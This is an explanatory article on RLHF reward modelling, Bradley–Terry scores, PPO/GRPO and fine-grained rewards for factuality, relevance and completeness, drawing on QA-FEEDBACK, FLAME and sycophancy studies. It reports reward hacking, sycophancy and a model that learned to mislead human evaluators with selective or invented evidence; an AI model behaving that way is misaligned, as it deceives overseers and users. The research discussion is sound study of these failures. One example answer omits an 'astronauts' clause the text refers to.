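# Separate training rewards for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness in long answers

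## How language models are trained on rewards

A language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text, then train it further to answer questions in a form people find useful. Much of this further training uses rewards, which are numbers that grade the model's answers. The training procedure adjusts the model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Usually each answer gets one reward for its overall quality. For answers of a paragraph or more, developers can instead reward factual accuracy, relevance and completeness separately, often sentence by sentence.

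Suppose someone asks a model what causes the tides, and why most coasts get two high tides a day. The model replies:

The tides come mainly from the pull of the Moon. The Sun has no effect on them. Most coasts therefore see high water twice a day.

The sentence about the Sun is false, because the Sun raises tides a little under half as large as the Moon's. The clause about astronauts is true but has nothing to do with the question. The "therefore" isn't justified, because the reply never explains the second high tide. Water bulges on the side of the Earth facing away from the Moon as well as on the near side, and a coast passes through both bulges as the Earth turns. So the answer contains a factual error, an irrelevance and an omission. Wu, Hu and colleagues built a separate reward for each of these three kinds of fault in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model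 Training* (2023).

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

A language model trained only to predict the next word does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers therefore first train it to imitate good example answers. They then train the resulting model with reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn from rewards on the learner's own attempts. In reinforcement learning, the policy is what chooses the actions. A language model's actions are words, so the policy is the model being trained.

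Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements of answers, and then trains the language model to raise the predicted score. The reward model is needed because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and paying people to grade every attempt would cost too much. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts to train the language model on example answers, 33,000 to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements.

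People are inconsistent when they score answers, and one person's six may be another's eight, so it is easier to ask them which of two answers is better, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. OpenAI collected these comparisons faster by having contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

Turning these choices into a number takes a small piece of statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. Assume that every answer has some positive strength, and that one answer beats another with a probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Now write each strength as e raised to a score s. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the preferred answer's strength leaves

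P(preferred beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(preferred) − s(rejected))) = σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)),

where σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs one number in place of a next word. Training adjusts it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the pairwise loss:

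loss = −ln σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model currently scores the tides answer (A) at 0.4 and a rival answer (B) at 1.2. B leaves out the astronauts and explains both high tides properly, but it repeats the mistake about the Sun. A labeller prefers B. The 0.8 difference in scores means the reward model had assigned B a 69% chance of winning, so the loss is 0.37. If the labeller had picked A, the loss would have been 1.17 and the correction to the reward model more than twice as strong, because its size is one minus the probability the model assigned to the labeller's choice.

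The reward model outputs a preference score, a single number for the overall quality of an answer, learned from people's choices between answers. The score has no natural zero, because adding ten to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged. A score of 0.4 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same question. OpenAI set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' example answers averaged 0. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs of answers and needs no separate reward model.

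### From a score to a changed policy

With a reward model in hand, training becomes a loop. The policy writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters. What drives the change is the advantage, meaning how much better than expected an answer, or a part of it, turned out:

advantage = reward obtained − reward expected.

The update makes words with a positive advantage more likely in that context and words with a negative advantage less likely. Subtracting the expected reward matters because a reward of 0.7 is higher than expected on a hard question and lower than expected on an easy one. The two most common algorithms in work on long answers differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

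PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, the value network, to estimate at every word how much reward is still to come. The advantage of word t, in its simplest form, is

A(t) = R(t) − V(t),

with R(t) the reward that actually arrived from that word onward and V(t) the value network's estimate just before the word. In ordinary RLHF the preference score arrives only at the last word, so the value network has to work out what the earlier words contributed. Take answer A again, with its final score of 0.4. Suppose the estimate stands at 0.6 when the sentence about the Sun begins and has fallen to 0.3 by the time it ends. The first word of the false sentence then gets an advantage of −0.2, and the first word of the next sentence gets +0.1. Blame has landed in roughly the right place. But it did so only because the value network had already picked up, from the final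 scores of many other answers, that sentences like this one tend to bring the score down. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points to the weakness here: when only the last word receives a score, it may be hard to train a value network that is accurate at each word. The network is also typically about as large as the policy. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, count four models in a PPO run, namely the policy, the value network, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy.

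GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without the value network. The policy writes several answers to the same question (64 in that paper), and the group's average serves as the expectation:

A = (s − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose a group has four answers to the tides question. Answer C is just "because of the Moon", and answer D is answer A with the sentence about the Sun corrected.

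| Answer | Faults | Preference score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | false sentence, digression, missing explanation | 0.4 | −0.49 |
| B | false sentence | 1.2 | +1.48 |
| C | missing explanation | 0.1 | −1.23 |
| D | digression, missing explanation | 0.7 | +0.25 |

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all questions on a common scale. As Lambert discusses, it also turns small differences in score into large advantages on questions where the answers score nearly the same.

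Both algorithms also limit the size of each step. They divide a word's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Once this ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer increases the objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced this clipping to remove the incentive for very large changes.

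### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Clipping restrains one step, but thousands of small steps can still carry the policy a long way. The usual guard is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. It charges the policy for drifting away from the model as it was before this training:

reward after penalty = s − β · ln(p(answer) / p₀(answer)).

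Here p is the current policy's probability of giving the answer, p₀ is the frozen copy's probability of giving it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If answer B has become 20 times as likely as at the start, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, and B's reward drops from 1.2 to 0.9. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward word by word, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the quantity that training minimises.

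The reward model learned from a limited set of answers, so its scores are most reliable on similar text. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty for drift keeps the policy's output close to that text. Lambert observes that many developers now switch the penalty off when they train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A reward for the factual accuracy of a long answer falls between these two cases, because the claims can be checked against evidence but the checker makes mistakes.

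The KL penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward without making the improvement the reward was meant to measure. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists reward hacking among the documented failures of RLHF. A familiar example involves length. If labellers tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy can then raise its reward by adding more about astronauts. The KL penalty discourages this but doesn't rule it out, because it depends on how far the probabilities have moved and treats useful explanation and padding alike.

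### What a single score leaves out

A single score can also go wrong on accuracy without any reward hacking. In the invented group of four, the reward model does penalise the factual error, because D differs from A only in the corrected sentence and scores 0.3 higher. But the GRPO update still favours the false claim that the Sun has no effect. The claim appears in A, with an advantage of −0.49, and in B, with +1.48, which gives a rough sum of +1.0 in its favour. The correct statement appears only in D and gets +0.25. This round of training therefore increases the likelihood of the false claim more than that of the correct one, because the false claim was in the answer that was best in other respects.

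Training repeats over thousands of questions, so false sentences will appear in both good and bad answers. If the reward model lowers the score for false sentences, training should make them less likely on average, provided that errors are unrelated to the other qualities people like. This is doubtful in long answers. A more complete answer makes more statements, each of which could be wrong, so the number of errors may well rise with completeness.

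The score does not show how much each fault lowered it. A's 0.4 reflects a false sentence, a digression and an omission, but an answer whose only fault was one serious falsehood could also score 0.4. The human data have the same gap, because when a labeller chose B over A, no reason was recorded. Wu and colleagues criticize holistic feedback on long texts because it does not indicate which aspects of the output influenced the preference.

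Someone still has to decide how much a false sentence counts against a missing explanation. With a single preference score, labellers make this decision implicitly each time they choose between answers, and their instructions can shift the weighting. OpenAI's instructions shifted it by asking labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user in the comparisons that trained InstructGPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

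A separate accuracy reward would penalize the sentence about the Sun in both A and B, however good the rest of B might be. But training could still sacrifice accuracy for fluency, completeness or the user's approval. Reinforcement learning needs a single quantity to increase, so the separate rewards must be combined before the policy is updated. If they are simply added up over the whole answer, B can still score highest because its completeness can outweigh its false sentence.

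## What a single preference score does to factual accuracy

A separate accuracy reward takes time and money to build, so a developer should first find out whether the preference score already penalises false statements enough. It may not, because people comparing long answers cannot check every fact, so they choose partly by easily seen qualities such as fluency, length, confidence and agreement with the user. The reward model learns these preferences from their choices, and training then pushes the policy towards answers the reward model scores highly, whether or not they are true.

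DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, makes the strongest version of the argument, describing RLHF as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". DeVilling argues from the philosophy of language and ran no experiment. Other researchers' experiments support the weaker claim that accuracy usually affects the score, but often less than appeal does.

### What raters notice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

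Those ratings don't show whether people missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind, but a second experiment suggests that they missed many. Hosking and colleagues told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for the assertive answers. Crowdworkers also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the cautious answers actually contained fewer. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more confident.

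Citations tell a rater where to look, but irrelevant ones can also make an answer more appealing. In *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of users' votes on answers from models with web search, they did so almost as much as supporting citations (regression weights of 0.27 and 0.29). But Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that people preferred fewer but more diverse citations on science questions.

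### How appeal gets into the score

If a reward model gives long answers high scores, it could be biased toward length, or the long answers could be better. To tell the two apart, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any polish from rewriting is present in both.

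Three people judged each of the 100 pairs made for each feature, and their majority view counted as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same open collection of preferences, scored the same pairs. The models scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. They favoured the version with more jargon in 48% of pairs, compared with 21% for people. They also favoured the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. Lists were the exception: the models favoured them in about 90% of pairs, and people did about as often.

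Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the response that agreed more with the user about half the time, and reward models did so at a similar rate. But three general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the more agreeable response roughly 75 to 85% of the time when judging the same pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with a model of this kind may reward flattery more.

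These results suggest that a reward model can have weaknesses its raters don't share, contrary to the usual account. People mostly rejected jargon when the rewriting isolated it. But in the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer had won 54% of the time, perhaps because jargon tends to come with expertise. The reward models learned the association but not the reason for it. Poor labels seem to make such shortcuts worse. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping half the labels in a preference dataset raised the correlation between length and reward from 0.16 to 0.39.

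Bharadwaj and colleagues show that appeal affects the score, but not that it can outweigh truth, because none of the rewrites deliberately introduced a false fact. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested appeal against truth directly in five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. All five models favoured a wrong answer without the hedge over the same answer with it. Hedging the correct answer made the models rank it above a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer on 24 to 63% of the questions they otherwise got right.

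Older reward models favoured long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that several newer ones penalise them, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and overcorrected. So a developer can't assume that a bias reported in the older literature still exists in a current reward model, or that it still runs in the same direction.

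### When training amplifies the bias

A biased score changes the policy only if the policy can earn more reward by exploiting the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, the fault for which OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025. They start from a known result about training with a KL penalty. If training runs to its ideal end point, the probability of each answer is proportional to

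p₀(answer) · e^(s/β),

where p₀ is the answer's probability before training, s its preference score and β the strength of the KL penalty. Now sort the possible answers into those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(s/β) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones.

Suppose a user writes, "The Sun has no effect on the tides, does it?" Before training, the policy agrees 20% of the time. Each answer that agrees scores 0.9, and each answer that corrects the user scores 0.4. With the penalty coefficient β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, so the policy agrees 40% of the time. Halving β to 0.25 raises that to 65%.

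The condition reduces to comparing average scores when the KL penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, the highest-scoring answers dominate, so a few agreeable answers with exceptional scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average. Training has little sycophancy to amplify if the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average scores between agreeing and correcting answers to labellers' choices between them. If the Bradley–Terry model fits those choices, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of choosing them are positive. A majority for agreement in most pairs isn't enough. If labellers choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs but 1% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are negative and correcting answers score higher on average.

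To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then optimised for the score without any training, using best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the score favoured agreement and fell on the others. So on most prompts, selecting by the same score favoured the truth, which doesn't fit DeVilling's picture of indifference. Even so, the model was more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before it.

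Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief:

λ = β · ln(average e^(s/β) of agreeing answers / average e^(s/β) of correcting answers),

or zero if that comes out negative. In the tides example λ is 0.5, the whole gap in scores, and agreement returns to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting one, this penalty yields the policy closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They did not train a model with it. Using it requires a detector for agreement and a way of knowing that the user's belief is false, and a developer who has the latter has already built part of an accuracy reward.

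Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and added a penalty for length. Its answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy. Preference training therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, though this evidence comes from only one small model and one reward model.

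### False claims in ordinary training

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) report the best-known measurement of the damage to factual accuracy in long answers. They followed Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, through ordinary training and counted the claims in the biographies it wrote. An automatic checker split each biography into short claims and compared them with reference text. Factual precision is the share of claims the checker found supported.

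| Model | Supported claims | False claims | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After imitating human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After preference training as well | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME, imitation stage | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% |
| FLAME, both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

False claims per biography rose from 13.5 to 35.0. Preference training caused less than half of that increase, and imitating human answers caused more of it. The model, rather than humans, supplied the preferences by judging its own answers. The biographies also got longer, which adds true claims as well as false ones. On a broader set of factual requests, preference training raised false claims from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer, while precision improved slightly, from 38.6% to 41.6%.

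Lin and colleagues found a likely reason for the harm from imitation in a pilot with a smaller model. They trained it on biographies written with the help of a search tool, which were more accurate than those it wrote unaided. The model still ended up less accurate than when it was trained on its own unaided biographies. The effect was much larger in preference training. Precision fell to 23.5% when the search-assisted biography was preferred and the model's own was rejected, compared with 41.6% when both were the model's own and the checker ranked them. Lin and colleagues concluded that examples full of facts the model hasn't learned teach it to make claims beyond what it has learned.

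FLAME changes both the imitation stage and the preference stage. The model first separates instructions that call for facts from those that don't, such as requests for a story. In the imitation stage, it still trains on human answers to the non-factual instructions, but for factual ones it trains on answers it gave before any further training. In the preference stage, FLAME adds a second set of pairs to the ordinary ones. For each factual instruction, a separate reward model looks up the claims in several of the policy's answers, and the most and least accurate answers become the preferred and rejected ones. Lin and colleagues discard pairs whose answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction, so that the remaining pairs mostly teach accuracy.

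FLAME's full method produced fewer false claims than ordinary training and slightly more supported ones, but still about twice as many false claims as the starting model. A judge model preferred its answers to the ordinarily trained model's 51.2% of the time. Training on the factual pairs alone, after ordinary imitation, cut false claims further, to 23.9, but the judge then preferred the answers only 40.8% of the time. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several such methods, FLAME's reward ranked the starting model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME.

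Newer models show the same problem less uniformly. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) applied DPO to seven models and had GPT-4o-mini grade the factual reliability of their answers. The share of answers with failing grades rose in five models and fell in two. The two that improved had started with by far the highest shares, over 40%. Perhaps even a crude preference signal helps a model that makes a great many errors, but is more likely to make a more accurate model worse.

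### Why preferences sometimes improve accuracy

Preference training can reduce factual errors. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the comparison model was trained only on preferences, and its share of sentences free of detected factual errors rose from 74.9% to 78.1%. The raters had reference passages, took about six minutes per question, and were told to judge by all the errors they could find.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model had to choose between two answers to a hard question and argue for its choice. Evaluators had the source passage and earned double for a correct judgement. After preference training, they accepted the model's answer 9.4 percentage points more often, although it was barely more often right. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before training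 and 70.2% after. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

One difference is time, since Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens. But time can't be the whole explanation, because a second reward model, trained on judgements people made without a time limit, produced much the same result.

The easiest way for the policy to raise its score probably matters as much. The model in Wu and colleagues' experiment had the relevant passages in its prompt, so it could raise its score by sticking to them. Wen and colleagues' model faced questions that were hard even with the passage, and arguing persuasively for a wrong answer may have been easier than finding the right one. FLAME's model wrote biographies from memory, so adding detail soon meant guessing. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a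 time, so this explanation is an inference from a few quite different set-ups.

A single preference score may be enough when answers are short, the evidence is in the prompt, raters have time to check the answers, and the reward model reads the same evidence. The case for a separate accuracy reward is strongest when the model writes at length from memory, or when its sources are too long for a rater to search.

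### Correcting one fact

A developer can test a particular reward model by correcting one known false statement in an answer, changing nothing else, and measuring how much the preference score moves. In the invented tides example, correcting the sentence about the Sun turns answer A into D, which has a 57% chance of beating A under the Bradley–Terry model. Answer B, which keeps the false sentence but fixes A's other faults, has a 69% chance of beating A. This reward model gives a higher score when the error is corrected, but it would reward the policy more for fixing the other faults.

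One pair proves little, so the test needs a hundred or more pairs across the subjects that users ask about. The errors should be ones that the policy made by itself. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a test set for reward models, compared ways of choosing the wrong answers and found that reward models had the most trouble with sets containing only natural errors, although the differences were small. Planted errors may therefore make a reward model seem better at detecting errors than it is.

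The two versions should also match in length and tone. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), "Rome" got the highest score as the answer to a question about the capital of Italy. Adding the incorrect "also known as The City of Love" lowered the score, but so did adding the correct "also known as The Eternal City". The two longer answers should be compared with each other, since comparing either with plain "Rome" mixes accuracy with brevity. If a language model makes the corrections, both versions should go through the same rewriting step, as in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs.

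The useful measurements are how often the corrected version scores higher and how large the average increase is relative to the usual spread of scores among answers to the same question. It also helps to score other edits to the same answers, such as adding a hedge or a sentence that agrees with the user. If a hedge lowers the score more than a false statement does, the policy will gain more from sounding sure than from being right, and the score should be fixed or supplemented with a separate accuracy reward.

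A reward model can pass this test and still favour false answers that are better in other ways, as it favours B. Best-of-N selection can check for this and takes little compute. An evaluator can draw, for example, 16 answers to each question and compare the number of false claims in the highest-scoring answer with the number in a randomly chosen one. If the highest-scoring answers contain more false claims, training on the score will probably increase false claims too. Both checks need to be repeated on answers from the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction has removed a bias or only moved it.

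## Defining the error types and labelling examples

A developer who wants a separate accuracy reward must first decide what counts as an error. This is hard because a sentence can be true but absent from the sources, or false but so irrelevant that it should be removed anyway. Wu and colleagues wrote rules for such cases, hired crowdworkers to mark the errors in about 3,350 answers, and trained three reward models, each to detect one kind of error.

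Their dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, adapts ASQA, an earlier collection of factual questions that have more than one reasonable answer. For example, a good answer to "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" names both Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, because Meighen took over from Borden that year. The human-written answers average about 65 words. In ASQA, a system has to find its own evidence in Wikipedia, but QA-FEEDBACK supplies the relevant passages with each question, so the policy and the labellers work from the same text. QA-FEEDBACK has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development (choosing between versions of a model) and 948 for testing.

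Wu and colleagues used 1,000 of the training questions to train T5-large, a small language model, to imitate the human-written answers. This model then answered the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions once each, and the workers labelled those answers. The labels therefore describe mistakes made by the same model that was later trained with reinforcement learning.

### Three kinds of error

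| Category | What the worker marks | Segment | Agreement between workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | text that is neither an answer nor crucial background, repeats earlier text, or makes no sense | sub-sentence (split at commas and semicolons) | 83% |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | a statement that the passages contradict or don't mention | sentence | 92% |
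| Missing information | an answer or crucial background that the passages contain and the policy left out | whole answer | 85% |

The factual category measures whether an answer agrees with the passages, not whether it is true. A true statement counts as an error if no passage mentions it, unless it is common sense, such as a bicycle having two wheels. A worker who knows nothing about Canadian politics can therefore label the answer reliably. A policy trained on the labels also learns to follow its sources, even when they are wrong.

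Background is harder to judge. Workers could see a human-written reference answer, and the instructions define background as crucial if the reference uses it. The policy should include such background only if the passages also contain it. The rule for direct answers is looser, since the policy should give every answer found in the passages, even one that the reference leaves out. Wu and colleagues supplied the reference so that they could fairly compare their method with training on human answers, and they say that labelling shouldn't need it in practice. But without a reference, a developer needs another way to decide which background is crucial.

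Each marked span gets only one label, and irrelevance takes priority, so workers don't check an irrelevant span for truth. This saves them from researching text that should be removed anyway. Workers put 76% of the marked spans in the irrelevance category and 24% in the factual error category, but the 24% leaves out any false statements that were also irrelevant.

### Labelling one answer

Suppose the policy answers the question about Canada like this:

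Robert Borden led Canada through the First World War and was prime minister until 1920. Arthur Meighen then held the office until 1926. Borden was Chancellor of Queen's University until 1935.

| Part of the answer | Relevance | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Borden was prime minister until 1920, | no error | no error |
| having led Canada through the First World War. | depends on the reference answer | no error, or not checked if irrelevant |
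| Arthur Meighen then held the office until 1926. | no error | error |
| Borden was Chancellor of Queen's University until 1935. | error | not checked |

According to the passages, Meighen lost the 1921 election, so the second sentence contains a factual error. The third sentence is also false, because Borden's term as Chancellor ended in 1930, but it gets only a relevance label.

The clause about the war is the borderline case. It is true, the passages support it, and it gives information about Borden. It is crucial background if the reference answer mentions the war and irrelevant otherwise. Marking it irrelevant would also remove the correct direct answer in the same sentence from the fact detector's training data. Wu and colleagues left out every sentence that had a relevance error but no factual one, because workers had not checked the whole sentence.

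Now suppose the passages and the reference both give July as the month of the handover. The answer is then incomplete, and the worker marks the passage sentence that contains the month. Workers also recorded what kind of information each marked sentence would have supplied. Of these sentences, 31% held a missing answer, 42% major background and 27% minor background. Workers judged three quarters of all answers incomplete.

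Finally, the worker corrects the answer with as few changes as possible. If the worker deletes the clause about the war, the corrected answer might read, "Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920. Arthur Meighen then held the office until 1921." These corrected versions later supplied the training data for the completeness detector.

### Agreement and cost

To choose the segments, Wu and colleagues had two workers label each of 300 answers. The two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they usually agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained a relevance error and whether a sentence contained a factual one. Rewarding individual words would have relied on boundaries that people don't agree on.

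The agreement figures are inflated because workers sometimes agree by chance. If two workers each labelled a random three quarters of the answers incomplete, they would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 85% agreement on completeness is a moderate improvement over chance. Relevance errors affected nearly half the sub-sentences, so chance agreement would be near 50% and 83% is a larger improvement. Factual labels were less evenly split, so part of the 92% agreement comes from the many sentences in which neither worker found an error.

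Workers took about six minutes to mark and correct one answer. They took the same time per question to give ordinary preferences, though this meant comparing four answers in all six possible pairs. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. At these rates, labelling the 2,853 training answers took roughly 285 hours, and writing new ones would have taken over 700. Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers by reviewing about 70 submissions to a trial task, and kept checking their work. The workers earned an average of $1.65 per question. A developer who selects workers less carefully may get noisier labels for the same money.

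### Training the detectors

All three detectors start from Longformer, a language model designed to read long inputs, which here outputs labels or scores instead of text. The relevance and factual-error detectors are trained to output "error" or "no error" at a marker placed before each segment of the answer. A segment counts as wrong if any part of it overlaps a marked span, so one wrong date makes the whole sentence an error. The relevance detector's training data omits marked spans of fewer than five words, because most of them carried little information or came from overly strict workers. During reinforcement learning, each segment receives a reward of +1 if the detector finds no error and −1 if it does, before weighting.

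The fact detector receives the question, the passages and the answer, but the relevance detector receives only the question and the answer because Wu and colleagues thought the passages wouldn't help it. Workers judged background by what the reference answer contained, which the relevance detector doesn't receive either. It can therefore only estimate from the question whether a human writer would have mentioned the war.

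The completeness detector gives the whole answer a score, and learns from pairs of answers with the same pairwise loss as a preference model. No worker compared answers for completeness, however. Wu and colleagues built the pairs automatically:

1. A program matches each sub-sentence of the corrected answer to the passage sentence with the most similar wording. The matches form a list of the passage sentences that a complete answer should draw on.
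2. The starting policy writes four answers to the same question, and the program matches them to the passages in the same way.
3. In each pair of these answers, the one whose matches overlap more with the list counts as more complete.

This produced 6,821 pairs. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of the matches by hand and found over 90% correct, which they attributed to the policy often copying from the passages. Matching by shared words would probably work less well for a policy that paraphrases. This method also credits an answer for using the right passage sentence even if the answer gets the content wrong. For example, "Meighen held the office until 1926" could still match a passage sentence about Meighen's time in office.

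### How accurate the detectors are

The relevance detector classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the fact detector 77.8% of sentences. The completeness detector picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs. A preference model trained on the workers' overall choices picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that judging overall quality is vaguer and more subjective than judging one kind of error.

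That may be right, but the four figures aren't directly comparable, because accuracy at classifying segments depends on how common errors are. In the training data, 52% of the sub-sentences and 68% of the sentences had no error. If the development data are similar, a detector that labelled every segment "no error" would be about 52% accurate on relevance and 68% on facts. The relevance detector would then be about 17 points better than this baseline, and the fact detector only about 10. Their F1 scores, which count both missed errors and false alarms, are almost equal at 68.5 and 67.5.

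Guessing would give 50% accuracy for the two models that compare answers. People chose the better answer in each pair for the preference model, while a word-matching program chose it for the completeness detector. The program's consistent rule may be easier to learn than human taste. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the preference model's low score, since it had 14,981 training pairs, more than twice as many as the completeness detector. All four accuracy figures are probably a little high, because Wu and colleagues used the development questions both to select the best version of each model and to measure its accuracy.

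The relevance detector rarely marked a direct answer as irrelevant. In a sample of 20 of its mistakes, all involved background information, as might be expected given what its input leaves out. The fact detector often misjudged sentences that heavily rephrased the passages. If many of these mistakes were false alarms, training on the detector would encourage the policy to copy. The detector did better on false direct answers, such as a wrong name or date, catching more than 80% of them. Such answers made up over 80% of the factual errors that workers had marked.

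### Five categories for open questions

The three categories suit questions that come with passages, but many users ask questions without supplying sources. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, had experts label answers to such questions. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, contains 698 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each with its top-voted Reddit answer and an answer by GPT-4. Experts in seven fields, from physics to law, marked about 1,800 error spans and explained each one. They used their own knowledge and looked up sources, spending 15 to 20 minutes on each question.

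Three of the five error types (factuality, relevance and completeness) have counterparts in QA-FEEDBACK, but the boundaries differ. Sachdeva and colleagues treat unfinished sentences and poor logical flow as incompleteness, whereas Wu and colleagues group incoherence with irrelevance. Their test for relevance, which needs no reference answer, is whether the answer would be just as good without the text. This test can count true background information as irrelevant. In one example from the instructions, someone asks why a migraine can cause a temporary loss of vision, and the remark that such migraines aren't always painful is labelled irrelevant.

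The fourth type, question misconception, covers false assumptions in the question. Experts found them in about 40% of the technology and economics questions. QA-FEEDBACK has no equivalent, so its labels don't directly show whether a policy corrects a user's false belief or goes along with it. The policy isn't responsible for the question, so a reward would need a further label for how the answer deals with the assumption. The fifth type concerns references, which here include examples and analogies as well as links. Experts judged whether each one helped the reader. GPT-4 sometimes invented links, which a developer may prefer to treat as factual errors.

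Human and GPT-4 answers both did well on factuality and relevance and worse on completeness and references. A developer whose policy has similar strengths and weaknesses may gain more from a completeness reward than from an accuracy reward. But this depends on the standard the experts applied for completeness, since an expert can nearly always think of something to add to a short answer for beginners.

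The best segment size may also depend on the data. In HaluQuestQA, 64% of relevance errors but only 52% of factual errors covered at least a whole sentence. Wu and colleagues, however, chose smaller segments for relevance than for facts. Perhaps people on Reddit digress for whole sentences, while T5 tends to copy an unnecessary clause along with a useful one.

Missing information is difficult to assign to a particular sentence. Sachdeva and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to identify the sentences that experts had marked as incomplete. On a test set of about 50 answers, it picked the right sentence 37% of the time, a neighbouring one 24% and an unrelated one 39%. When the experts had marked an entire answer as incomplete, the researchers had to give every sentence in it the same label. These difficulties support Wu and colleagues' decision to score completeness once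 for the whole answer.

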